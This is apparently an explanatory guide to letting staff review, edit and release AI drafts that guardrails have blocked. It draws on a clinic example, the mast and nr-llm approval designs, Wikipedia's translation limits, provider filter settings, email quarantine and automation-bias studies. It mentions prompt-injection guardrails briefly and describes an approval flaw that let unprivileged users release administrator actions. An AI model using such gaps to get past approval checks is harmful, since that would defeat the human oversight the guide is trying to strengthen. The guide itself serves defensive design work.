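The third policy works best for the clinic, but it can fail on the second edit. If her review exempts the draft from the whole privacy rule, the other patient's number goes out unchecked. The software can prevent this by recording the number she reviewed and treating any other number as a new finding, which she has to confirm once. This adds a step to the correct edit too, but it takes a few seconds and doesn't leave the text blocked. Findings from a language-model judge should work the same way, because the judge's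 verdicts can vary, and a binding verdict might block a good correction by chance.

mast, a system in which AI agents propose changes to computer clusters, has a version of the third policy. Its approval package, documented on pkg.go.dev, is a different one from the package with signed approvals. In version 0.4.0, from August 2026, an operator can replace the details of a proposed tool call. The software first checks that the new details have the form that the tool requires, then compares the edited call with the operator's standing rules. As in Pydantic's software, a rule that forbids the call still stops it, even though a person has consented. If the edit fails, mast refuses it and doesn't try to run some narrower version. It also refuses an edit that contains no details, because the operator probably meant to approve. The clinic should likewise refuse an empty edit box, or a patient could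 receive a blank email.

### Wikipedia's limits on unedited translations

Wikipedia's Content Translation tool gives volunteers a machine translation of an article to correct. When a volunteer tries to publish, the tool calculates how much of the machine's text remains unmodified and blocks the translation if too much does. This guardrail is meant to make volunteers review the translation, but it measures only how much they changed.

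The original default blocked a translation when more than 99% of the whole text was unedited. In a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, developers proposed lowering this to 95%. Communities can also set their own limits. The same ticket lists 95% for Chinese, 90% for Vietnamese, 79% for Czech, 70% for Indonesian and 45% for Kurdish. The Chinese Wikipedia first tried 70%, but developers reversed this because it was too strict, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

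The tool also warns about individual paragraphs. At first, it did so when more than 75% of a paragraph was unmodified. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, developers then noticed that perfectly reviewed paragraphs could still be 76% or 77% unmodified, and suggested raising the threshold to 80%. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust default paragraph limit for MT from 80% to 85%* shows that they later raised it again because the tool was still flagging paragraphs that people may have reviewed well. A user also reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the tool had counted a person's own translation as machine translation.

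In a dispute from April and May 2025, recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Translator claims 100% of text of the article is not translated*, a Serbian volunteer complained that the translation tool wouldn't publish a complete translation. The volunteer had planned to correct the obvious errors, publish, and finish the work in a different editor. A developer replied that the limit was intentional and that the tool can't assess the quality of a machine translation. The volunteer objected to having to make "superficial changes to already well translated text". The block may have been partly justified, since another Serbian speaker found errors in the translation. But a volunteer could have passed the limit by rewording correct sentences and leaving those errors in place.

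*Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles* (Velaga, 2024) casts doubt on the percentages. Velaga analysed about 500,000 translated articles that volunteers had created with the tool over two years. Editors later deleted some of them, often for poor quality. Among articles by people who had edited before, the deleted ones averaged 61% machine text and the surviving ones 72%, the opposite of what we would expect if more human editing made better articles. The pattern remained when Velaga allowed for the article's length, the author's experience and other factors, but the effect was small. An increase in the share of machine text from 60% to 75% went with a 2.5% relative fall in the chance of deletion.

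This doesn't show that editing harms articles, because people probably edit most where the machine translation is worst, and the tool had already blocked the least edited translations, so they never entered the data. Deletion is also a rough measure of quality. Editors deleted 7.4% of translated articles on the 11th to 20th largest Wikipedias but only 1.6% on those outside the top 50, where fewer people check new pages. But the evaluation does show that the amount of editing poorly predicts which articles survive. Velaga recommended basing the limits on features such as references and links as well.

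Wikimedia Phabricator's 2025 *Follow-up analysis of factors affecting deletion rate of translated articles* found that the number of articles a person had already created was the best predictor of whether their translation survived. Translations with more references were also deleted less often, but the discussion includes a warning against turning this into a rule. The statistical model would predict a much better chance of survival for a one-sentence article with 50 references than for one with a single reference, although editors would most likely delete both.

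Measuring how much a reviewer edited a text won't reveal some errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes AI-assisted translations from an organisation that pays its translators. One draft about a French family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but a Wikipedia editor checked the page and found that it didn't mention the family. Someone could have reworded every sentence of that draft without discovering that the citation was wrong.

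The clinic shouldn't require staff to change a draft to prove they have read it. The receptionist would then have to alter correct replies, and the post-editing figures suggest that such changes are a common source of new errors.

Wikimedia's developers have also proposed giving a person's review some weight without letting it cancel the check entirely. Under their plan for simpler limits, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the tool would block translations above 95% unedited text and show a warning between 85% and 95%. If a volunteer marked a paragraph as reviewed, the tool would subtract five percentage points from its unedited share, so a paragraph at 90% would count as 85%. Volunteers with a deleted translation in the previous 30 days would lose this allowance and face a limit of 85%. A five-point allowance wouldn't help much with a threshold that is wrong by more than that.

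### A new text needs a new approval

An edit changes the digest, so the software must compute a new one before anyone approves the text. Because the browser may alter line breaks, the server should store the edited text as it arrives, compute the digest from that stored copy, and show the copy to the receptionist to confirm. Her edit should also include the digest of the version she started from, so that if a colleague has changed the draft in the meantime, the server can reject her edit instead of overwriting the colleague's changes.

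If the clinic lets one person release a reply, confirming an edit can also approve it. If the clinic requires two people, an edit has to cancel any earlier approval. Suppose a nurse approves a draft, and the receptionist then corrects the phone number. The nurse must approve again because she hasn't seen the new number. The receptionist's confirmation can count as her own approval. If the nurse's first approval still counted after the edit, the receptionist could replace the whole message and send it as if both had approved it. Highlighting the changes would let the nurse check a small correction in a few seconds.

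mast is similarly cautious about edits. An operator can normally approve a set of related tool calls with one answer, but an answer that edits one call can't authorise the others. Every edit must also carry the operator's identity, which the software takes from the login and not from anything the operator types. pkg.go.dev explains that neither the model nor any existing rule has vetted the new details, so the operator's name is the only record of where they came from.

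### What to keep

The clinic should store the model's original text, the edited text, the differences between them and the reason for the edit. It also needs the editor's name and the guardrail's verdicts before and after the edit. Software can work out the differences from the two texts, so storing them separately is mainly useful for display.

mast keeps both versions because its ordinary log is misleading after an edit. The log contains the call that the model proposed, followed by the result of the call that the operator substituted. Without a further record, a reader would match the result to the wrong call. mast also stores the operator's answer separately from what the software then did, because it may refuse an edit that a person has approved.

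An edit alone may not show whether the guardrail was right. If a receptionist replaces a flagged number, she may be removing a patient's details, which means the guardrail was right, or updating an old extension, which means it flagged a harmless reply that contained a different error. Asking reviewers to choose a reason from a short list, such as "private details", "wrong fact" or "wording", would separate these cases.

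The original text may contain what the receptionist removed, so it needs the same encryption and deletion date as any other held output. After that date, the clinic can keep the reason and the verdicts without the texts. Operators' names also need protection. When mast exports its records for analysis, it replaces each operator's name with a digest, so an analyst can see that the same person made two decisions without learning who it was.

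### Using corrections to improve the guardrail

Developers can use the stored edits to find where the guardrail goes wrong. In the hypothetical week at the clinic, the strict classifier flagged 59 drafts, 50 of them harmless. Suppose they find that the only numbers in 30 of those 50 drafts came from the clinic's own website, and that staff either kept or updated them. The developers could then change the guardrail to allow the published numbers. Before making the change, they can test it on the stored drafts to confirm that it clears the 30 and still stops the 9 real disclosures.

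Corrections alone are a biased sample, however, because staff see only what the guardrail has flagged. The classifier also missed one disclosure that week, and the clinic has no correction for it because the reply went straight to a patient. The clinic can tell from its corrections that 85% of the flags were false positives, but not how many disclosures got through. If the developers rely only on corrections, they will find many reasons to loosen the guardrail and hardly any to tighten it.

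Wikipedia's developers raised the paragraph threshold after complaints and observations about well-reviewed text, while communities that could see the published translations asked for stricter limits. The clinic can similarly check what gets through by having someone read a random sample of replies that the guardrail passed. This is slow when breaches are rare. A sample of 50 from the week's 941 unflagged replies would have a 5% chance of including the missed disclosure. With the looser classifier, which lets four disclosures through, the chance of including at least one would be about 19%. The clinic can find more by also reading replies that scored just below the threshold, following up patients' complaints and testing the guardrail with invented disclosures.

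The clinic also needs records of the flagged drafts that staff accepted or rejected without editing. Staff edit the drafts they think are worth repairing, so a sample of edits leaves out harmless drafts that needed no change and drafts too bad to fix. mast therefore records approvals, rejections and edits in the same format. It also records calls that ran under an earlier approval of a whole set, because an export with only the calls that a person was asked about would misrepresent what the operator had authorised.

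## Which blocks can an operator override, and which not?

The receptionist can release the draft containing the physiotherapy desk's number because the clinic wrote the privacy rule and can decide when to make an exception. If the provider had blocked the draft, nobody at the clinic could have approved it. Whoever controls the rule can allow exceptions, even when the check runs on another company's computers. For example, Azure's optional filter for personal data, such as phone numbers, runs on Microsoft's servers, but it is off by default and each customer decides whether to use it. A clinic that had turned it on could turn it off again without asking anyone.

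### Changing a provider's filters

Any Azure OpenAI customer can choose how severe a text must be before the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm block it. Turning these filters off, even partly, requires Microsoft's approval, and only customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme can apply. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older version of its portal, says that annotate mode requires the same approval in these four categories. This mode would let an operator keep every flagged text and show it to a reviewer. Agents built in Microsoft's Foundry service don't have an annotate-only mode.

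An operator without consent can still review some flagged drafts. If it sets the filters to block only high-severity text, drafts rated low or medium arrive with their ratings attached, and its own software can hold them for review. The filters still block drafts rated high, so the operator never receives those.

The names of the settings make mistakes likely. A threshold of "low" is the strictest, because it blocks everything from low severity upwards. But Microsoft's current overview of guardrails labels it "least restrictive" and labels "high", which blocks only the worst content, "most restrictive". An operator who followed these labels to reduce false positives would get more of them. A new setting is therefore worth testing with a few mild texts.

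Azure also lets an operator choose a different filter configuration for a single call by naming it in the request. The configuration takes effect only when the operator calls the model again, so it can't release a draft that was already blocked. The patient would get a new draft, screened more leniently, instead of the one the receptionist had approved.

Small operators may be unable to get a provider's consent to change its filters. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) reports that a filter blocked a startup's prompt as high risk, even though the startup had chosen the most lenient settings available to it. The team found nothing in the prompt to justify the block and removed anything that a filter might misread, but the filter blocked it again. Microsoft then rejected the startup's application to modify the filters, giving the reason "Unmanaged", and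 said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

In another forum thread, *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) describes a problem closer to the clinic's. Müller's company makes software that writes up notes for psychologists and psychiatrists, and Azure blocked phrases that clinicians have to record, such as "no self-injury intentions". A Microsoft moderator replied that no per-call setting can turn off the core filter, although Microsoft makes narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical systems. The moderator suggested that a clinician review each transcript and pass only redacted or approved sections to the model. Approval alone wouldn't get a transcript through, because the filter would still receive the same words, but redaction might.

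These reports come from only two customers, and customers whose applications succeed have little reason to post about it. But Bell's refusal fits Microsoft's published conditions, and a small clinic should probably plan on the harm filters staying on.

Google lets any customer turn off Gemini's adjustable filters, but the "off" setting also stops Google from returning scores. Another setting, BLOCK_NONE, blocks nothing and still returns the scores, which an operator could use to decide which drafts to hold. Google Cloud restricts BLOCK_NONE to certain customers. The others can set the filters to block only the outputs with the highest ratings and use the scores on the rest, as on Azure.

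Google's always-on protections include a filter for sensitive personal information. This filter could well affect a clinic, because a correct reply to a patient may contain her own details. If it blocked such a reply by mistake, the clinic could not change a setting to allow it. Google also does not update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, so a false positive from one of them may last until the clinic moves to a newer model. The clinic should then retest its usual replies, since the new version may have different filters.

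### Consent for a type of work

AI companies also grant exceptions to organisations whose legitimate work a classifier may flag as dangerous. Security researchers, for example, analyse malware and write code that proves a flaw is real. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, gives approved applicants access to Claude models with fewer blocks, at one of three levels. An organisation applies once, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Individuals can get only the lowest level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest.

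Approval covers only security work on the organisation's own code and systems, so an organisation that wants to do such work for customers must apply again for each service. Anthropic's general usage policy still applies, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw approval. By default, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags, so an approved organisation faces fewer blocks but closer supervision.

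OpenAI runs a similar scheme. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), vetted defenders get fewer refusals from OpenAI's classifiers, but safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware. In OpenAI's example, someone without this access who thinks a block is wrong is advised to rephrase the request or apply to join.

Both schemes are exemptions, because they change how the provider treats an organisation's future requests. Neither company describes a way to release a single response that a classifier has already stopped. This is understandable, because a provider with millions of users can check an organisation's identity once far more easily than it can read each disputed text. But even if an operator can get the provider's consent, that doesn't help the patient waiting for this morning's reply.

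### Rules set elsewhere in the organisation

In a large organisation, the people who run an application may not control all of its guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets a central account impose a guardrail on every other account in the organisation. Departments and applications can add their own guardrails, and Bedrock enforces all of them together.

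Suppose the clinic belongs to a hospital group that bans phone numbers in this way. Even if the clinic relaxes its own rule, the group's guardrail still blocks the draft. The receptionist can't override it, and only the group's administrators can change it. The group may want this, since otherwise one busy clinic could weaken a protection for patients everywhere. The group then needs a way for clinics to report false positives, because its administrators won't see the patients who didn't get an answer.

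In Azure, by contrast, a guardrail attached to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the group puts a check for personal data on the model, and the clinic's developer attaches a guardrail without that check to the agent, the check no longer applies to the agent's replies. The developer may not realise they have removed it, and nobody will have approved an override. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail covers violence in the user's input and the final output but not in tool calls, so Azure doesn't scan the tool calls for violence.

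Operators that buy a finished application depend on the controls its maker provides. ServiceNow's customers can't write their own guardrails, but their administrators can choose whether the ready-made ones block text or only log it. Snyder explains that administrators can set the guardrail against offensive content separately for areas such as customer service and human resources, while the one against prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to manipulate the model) has a single setting for all products. An administrator who wanted to let through one text wrongly flagged as prompt injection would have to stop blocking prompt injection in every product. Because the guardrails can produce false positives, Snyder advises customers to try them with a small group before enabling them. That trial may be the best chance to find false positives in software that has no way to release a single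 blocked text.

### Should a person be able to overrule a fixed rule?

Where the clinic fully controls a rule, it has to decide whether staff may make exceptions. In Temporal's published recipe *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a language model sorts user-submitted texts into "safe", "review" and "block". Ordinary code then runs a final check, using fixed rules that change the verdict to "block" if the text contains a banned word, email address or phone number. The rules can only make a verdict stricter.

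In Temporal's example, a user writes that a product is great and gives an email address for a special deal. The model classifies the message as promotional but harmless and marks it "safe". The code then detects the address and blocks the message. It stores the model's reasoning with the new verdict, so a later reviewer can see that the two verdicts differed.

The rules run after the model, so a text the model marked "review", which a person would otherwise see, is blocked if it contains a phone number. This system would block the clinic's draft however the model had marked it, and the receptionist would not get to decide.

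Temporal chose this design because language models can make things up and attackers can manipulate them. That is a good reason for a rule to overrule a model, but a weaker one for it to overrule a person, such as the receptionist, who knows whose number is in the draft. But people get tired and hurried, and a persuasive caller can talk them into things, so a rule that staff can waive offers less protection when someone is pressuring them. Some rules exist so that no one has to make the same decision each time.

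The best test is probably what a match proves. A string with the exact form of the clinic's own access keys is almost certainly a key, and there is no good reason to email one to a patient. A phone number, by contrast, proves very little. The clinic could set its rules like this:

| The rule looks for | What a match usually means | Verdict | Who may release the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An access key | A real breach | Deny | Nobody |
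| A payment card number | A real breach, or occasionally another long number | Deny | Nobody, but staff can write a new reply |
| A medicine dose | Advice that needs clinical knowledge | Require approval | A nurse or doctor |
| A phone number | Often a harmless number | Require approval | A receptionist |

The card-number rule will sometimes block a reply it shouldn't, and the clinic accepts this because such replies are rare and staff can easily write another. A rule can reasonably be final if its mistakes are minor and the breaches it prevents are serious.

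The software needs only a small change from Temporal's recipe. Each rule returns its own verdict, and the strictest one applies:

```
ORDER = ["allow", "require_approval", "deny"]

def combine(verdicts):
    return max(verdicts, key=ORDER.index)
```

The software holds a draft with only a phone number for the receptionist to approve, but denies one that also contains an access key. If a draft contains a phone number and a dose, the software should also keep the list of rules the draft triggered, because the receptionist can approve the number but not the dose.

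### An approver needs the right to do what they approve

In August 2026, Netresearch found that nr-llm checked whether someone could approve requests but not whether that person could perform the action they were approving. Non-administrators with permission to approve tool calls could decide on other users' waiting runs. An approved run continues with the rights of the person who started it, so if an administrator had started the run, a non-administrator could approve a change that only administrators may make.

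Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its extensive rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. According to Netresearch's *ADR-133* (2026), an approval step that any permission holder can satisfy for any tool only queues requests and doesn't control access.

nr-llm now looks up the approver's current permissions and tests them against every pending tool call that would change something. If the approver couldn't make one of those changes, the software refuses the approval of the whole turn and returns the run to the inbox for someone else. It also refuses an approver whose account no longer exists or has been disabled. An automated account can't release a change at all, because it has no user permissions to test. The run still continues with the rights of the person who started it, so an approval now needs two sets of permissions where it used to need one.

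The software runs this check after comparing digests and before writing the audit entry. The check therefore applies to the request the approver saw, and a refused approval doesn't appear in the audit trail as a valid one. Netresearch exempted rejections and read-only tool calls from this check, as it did from its rule on audit entries.

When Netresearch added the check, none of nr-llm's built-in tools was marked as changing anything, so they had not yet exposed the gap. By December the extension had 23 tools that change a website.

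Netresearch's *ADR-171* (2026), a proposal, points out that an approver may still release a change to a record on which they have no rights. Permission to use a page-editing tool doesn't include permission to edit every page. In such a case nr-llm also withholds the preview of the change, to avoid showing the approver data they may not read, so they have to decide without it.

For finished texts, the clinic can apply the rule that nobody may release a message they couldn't have sent themselves. The rule applies to both the type of message and the patient. A receptionist may be allowed to send appointment details but not test results, and she may have no access to the file of a colleague who is also a patient. If she can't open the file, the software should send the draft to someone who can. It should check her permissions when she decides, not when she opened the page, because the clinic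 may have changed them in between.

### A second approver

By default, anyone who starts a run in nr-llm can also approve what it does. Netresearch's *ADR-172* (2026) added a setting called require_second_approver. When it is on, the software refuses an approval from the person who started the run and leaves the run in the inbox for a colleague. This applies to administrators too, because having more rights doesn't make someone a second reviewer of their own request. The person who started the run can still reject it.

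Each configuration of the software has its own setting, which is off by default. Netresearch rejected a single switch for the whole installation because the same website may run both an agent that can change pages and a less risky one that only reads them.

Despite its name, the setting requires only one approval, from someone other than the requester. This wouldn't help the clinic, because the patient's message starts the run through an automated account. No member of staff counts as the requester, so a single receptionist could still approve the reply alone. If the clinic wants two people to read a reply, its software must count approvals from two different accounts for the same digest. If everyone at the front desk shares a login, though, the software can't distinguish one approver from two.

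nr-llm also labels approved runs so that an auditor can see who was involved. Netresearch's *ADR-173* (2026) defines four labels:

- The person who started the run approved it.
- Someone else approved it.
- The record doesn't show who started it.
- The record doesn't show who approved it.

The list highlights only self-approval. The label doesn't block anything, but it helps where the setting is off, because managers might otherwise assume that a colleague had checked each run. The software derives the label from existing data, so it also appears on older runs. If a run needed several approvals and its starter gave even one of them, the list shows the whole run as self-approved, because Netresearch preferred to understate how much review took place. TYPO3's manual warns that an empty cell in the list doesn't mean that no approval was necessary, because the run may have been rejected or its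 records may have failed to load.

With two-person approval, a second reader may catch what the first one missed. The requirement also makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or someone with a stolen password, to send a harmful message. In the clinic's invented week, the strict classifier flags 9 disclosures. At that rate, if a receptionist wrongly approves one disclosure in ten, about 47 a year would get past her. A second reader who makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, would reduce this to about 5.

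Readers are seldom independent, though. If the second reader relies on the first and approves half of the disclosures the first lets through, about 23 a year get out. Each may take less care because the other is there. Adding a second reader also blocks more harmless drafts. If each reader rejects 5% of them, one reader stops 2 or 3 good replies a week and two stop about 5, and the second has to read about 48 more drafts.

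The larger practical risk is that no second person is available. Netresearch accepts that runs will get stuck if an organisation turns the setting on without giving anyone else the right to approve. In August 2026, nr-llm also didn't notify anyone that a decision was waiting. Netresearch questions whether separate approvers exist in practice, since it built the role "before meeting anyone who wants it."

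For a phone number, the benefit of a second approval wouldn't justify the extra work. A second approval makes more sense for a letter with test results or a message to every patient, because an error would do more damage and the clinic couldn't undo it. For these, the clinic should name a deputy for each approver and have the software alert both. The software should also hide the first approver's decision until the second has decided, so that the second is more likely to actually read the text.

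### How email quarantine handles the same problem

Email filters have long stopped some legitimate messages by mistake. Microsoft Defender and the filters built into Microsoft's cloud mailboxes can quarantine suspicious incoming email until someone releases or deletes it or it expires. Who may release a message depends on why the filter stopped it.

By default, recipients can read and release their own messages if the filter quarantined them as spam, bulk mail, ordinary phishing or suspected impersonation. They can't see messages quarantined as malware or "high confidence phishing" (phishing the filter is especially sure about), or messages caught by most of the organisation's own mail rules. Administrators can change many of these permissions, but according to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*, recipients can never release malware or high-confidence phishing themselves.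 Even if an administrator writes a policy that allows it, recipients can only request release, and an administrator decides.

Microsoft's email quarantine has several features that guardrails often lack. The recipient gets the same message that was stored. Who can release a message depends on how dangerous it is, and people who can't release it themselves may be able to ask someone who can. Releasing a message is separate from adding its sender to a list of safe senders, so a recipient can accept one email without exempting later ones from the same sender. Microsoft also logs every action that users and administrators take on quarantined messages.

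The clinic can't copy these permissions directly, because the risk falls on different people. Someone who releases spam to their own inbox mostly risks their own time, but malware can spread to colleagues, which is probably why Microsoft lets only administrators release it. When a receptionist releases a reply, it puts a patient at risk who has no part in the decision. So the clinic has reason to be stricter, even with mild flags, than Microsoft is with spam.

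Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* warns that the mail rule that stopped an email can stop it again after release, and so can another company's security software. An administrator can force the release, but the recipient may then get the email more than once.

Microsoft also warns that messages can be released by accident. Notification emails contain action buttons, and some security software checks incoming mail by following its links, which can trigger the "release" button. If the clinic emails its receptionists a link to each held draft, the link should only open the draft, and approval should require a login and a separate click.

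Administrators can release up to 100 messages at a time in the ordinary portal, and up to 200,000 with a more advanced tool. Bulk release makes sense after a faulty rule has caught a whole day's mail, but nobody reads 200,000 messages before releasing them. The record should therefore show such a release as a decision about the rule, so that no one later mistakes it for 200,000 individual approvals.

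### What the law requires

Some laws require human review or give it legal effect, but they leave most of the clinic's questions open.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses that the Act lists, so an operator should check which date applies to its system.

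Replies about appointments are very unlikely to count as high-risk. Even where Article 14 applies, it mainly protects the ability to reject an AI system's output. It doesn't give anyone a right to send a text that a guardrail has blocked, and it doesn't oblige a model's provider to lift its filters for a customer. It requires two approvers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In those cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

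Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule doesn't cover the clinic's private reply to a patient, because the reply isn't published, but it could cover an article about vaccination on the clinic's website.

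The Article doesn't define how thorough the review must be, or whether one click on "approve" is enough. In December 2025 the Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling, under which publishers who rely on the exception would document their review. An operator should work from the latest version of the code. In any case, the stored text, the reviewer's name and the time of approval would be useful evidence. The exception concerns only the label, so it doesn't make a false or unlawful text acceptable or authorise anyone to override a guardrail.

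American financial rules tie approval to a particular text. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, requires in Rule 2210 that a qualified principal of the firm approve each retail communication before its first use. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm has to keep a copy of it, with the principal's name and the date of approval. If software generated a new version after the approval and the firm sent that one, no one would have approved the text that investors received, and the firm's record would contain the old version.

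The rule doesn't prescribe digests or any other technical method, and it doesn't address guardrails. A principal's approval doesn't excuse a misleading message, because the rule's content standards still apply. Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors generally don't need advance approval, but the firm must supervise them. So a brokerage chatbot that writes a different answer to each customer may face different requirements from a newsletter written by the same model.

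### Who can lift each block

The last column of the table assumes that the operator's software has kept the text.

| Type of block | Who can lift it | Can someone release this one text? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's fixed filter, such as Google's for child sexual abuse material | Nobody at the operator | No |
| Provider's adjustable filter | The operator's administrators, within the provider's limits | No, the new setting applies only to later calls |
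| Provider's filter that needs consent to change | The provider, if it accepts an application | No, consent applies only to later calls |
| Guardrail imposed by a parent organisation | The parent organisation's administrators | Only if the parent organisation provides a way |
| Guardrail in bought software without a release step, such as ServiceNow's | The customer's administrators, by switching from blocking to logging | No |
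| Operator's own rule with a final verdict, such as one against access keys | Whoever may change the operator's policy | No |
| Operator's own rule that allows approval, such as the clinic's on phone numbers | A reviewer who could have sent the message themselves | Yes |
| Email quarantined as spam | By default, the recipient or an administrator | Yes |
| Email quarantined as malware or high-confidence phishing | An administrator, whom the recipient may be able to ask | Yes |

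## What should the reviewer see, and how well do reviewers judge?

A receptionist who is allowed to release a draft may still misjudge it. The review page may leave out information she needs to spot a mistake. Even with a good page, people who check a machine's work many times a day miss a lot of mistakes.

### What the page should show

For the draft with the physiotherapy desk's number, the clinic's page needs at least six things:

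| On the page | For this draft | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text, with subject line and attachments | The reply as the patient will receive it | Approving a summary or shortened preview that hides a bad sentence |
| The flagged passage, marked within the text | The desk's number | Overlooking the match, or judging the wrong one of two numbers |
| The rule and its reason | "Privacy rule: this message contains a phone number" | Reading for tone or spelling when the question is whose number it is |
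| The prompt and the sources | The patient's message and the desk's entry in the staff directory | Sending a harmless reply that is out of date or misses her question |
| The recipient | Her name and email address | Sending the right reply to the wrong patient |
| Any change since the page loaded | A warning if a colleague has edited the draft | Judging a version that no longer exists |

The server refuses an outdated decision anyway, so the warning in the last row mainly saves her time.

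Even the exact text of a request may not show a reviewer what will happen if they approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents that work with users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. Emails also have hidden parts. A link's text can differ from the address it opens, so the page should show both, and the receptionist should be able to open every attachment.

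Seeing the patient's message helps the reviewer most in catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reviewed material with planted defects and caught inserted items six to seven times more often than missing ones. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer can question only what they can name. This probably applies to people too. If the patient mentioned a swollen calf and the draft covers only her appointment, nothing in the draft looks wrong, so the receptionist would have to read her message to notice the omission.

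### What each button does

A lone "approve" button leaves staff to guess whether the software will send this text or write another. The clinic's page should have four buttons with plain labels:

- "Send this reply" delivers the stored text to the named recipient.
- "Correct this reply" opens the text for editing.
- "Don't send" closes the draft and adds the patient to a list of people to phone.
- "Write a new draft" closes the draft, calls the model again, and holds the result for her to read.

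The button for requesting a new draft should be separate from the send button, with a note that the current text will not be sent. "Retry" is a poor label for it because a receptionist could reasonably think it means trying to send the same text again.

### nr-llm's inbox, and privacy against informed review

nr-llm's approvals inbox handles proposed actions, not finished texts, but it already does several of these things. Besides showing the exact arguments of each proposed tool call and refusing stale decisions, it flags any tool that is no longer registered, according to TYPO3. If it can't read its database, it displays a warning instead of a blank list, so an empty inbox really does mean that nothing is waiting. At the clinic, a blank list caused by a database fault would leave patients without answers and staff unaware of them.

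The arguments are in a block that the administrator can collapse. This is fine for a long technical call, but the body of an email should be expanded when the page loads, because reading it is the whole task.

According to the manual, the approver's card doesn't include the conversation that led to the request, and the run's history omits prompts and model answers at every privacy level. An administrator who wants to watch them live has to use the playground. So an approver may see the exact text of a proposed email to a patient but be unable to tell from the card or the history whether the patient asked for it.

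Netresearch keeps this content out on purpose. Its approval events record who decided and when, but never the values. An approver can't judge arguments they can't see, so Netresearch made a narrow exception. The inbox reads the arguments from the saved run, shows them to people allowed to decide, and never copies them into an event or a log. The same exception could cover the patient's message, since the saved run already contains the conversation.

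The reviewer needs the content before the decision, while most of the privacy risk builds up afterwards, so privacy and informed review conflict less than they seem to. Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing. nr-llm clears the saved conversation when a run ends, so a manager who looks into a harmful message a month later can find out who approved it but can't tell from these records what that person read. The clinic also can't measure how well its staff judge drafts unless someone rereads a sample. A sensible compromise would show the reviewer everything while she decides, provided she is allowed to open that patient's file, and keep content out of the general history. One or two named auditors could open an encrypted copy for another 30 days or so.

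### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The study closest to the clinic's situation took place in primary care. Biro and colleagues (2025), as summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them in a simulation. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

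- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent them unedited. One doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

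The doctors' drafts were faulty about as often as those in the clinic's invented queue (22% compared with 15%). But nobody had flagged the doctors' drafts, and a flag might make a reviewer read more closely. It would probably help only if it concerned the real error. A flag on a phone number doesn't help a reviewer notice a missed blood clot, and may distract from it. The doctors also knew that no real patient would be harmed. With only 20 doctors, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a receptionist checking for clinical errors is unlikely to do better.

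Errors are hard to count. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also describes a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the software may have raised many false alarms, and we can't tell which from these two figures. An operator that measures its guardrail against its reviewers' decisions should allow for the possibility that the reviewers are wrong.

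### Trusting the machine's advice

Several experiments have measured how wrong advice from software affects people's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

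Training in the limits of AI doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on each.

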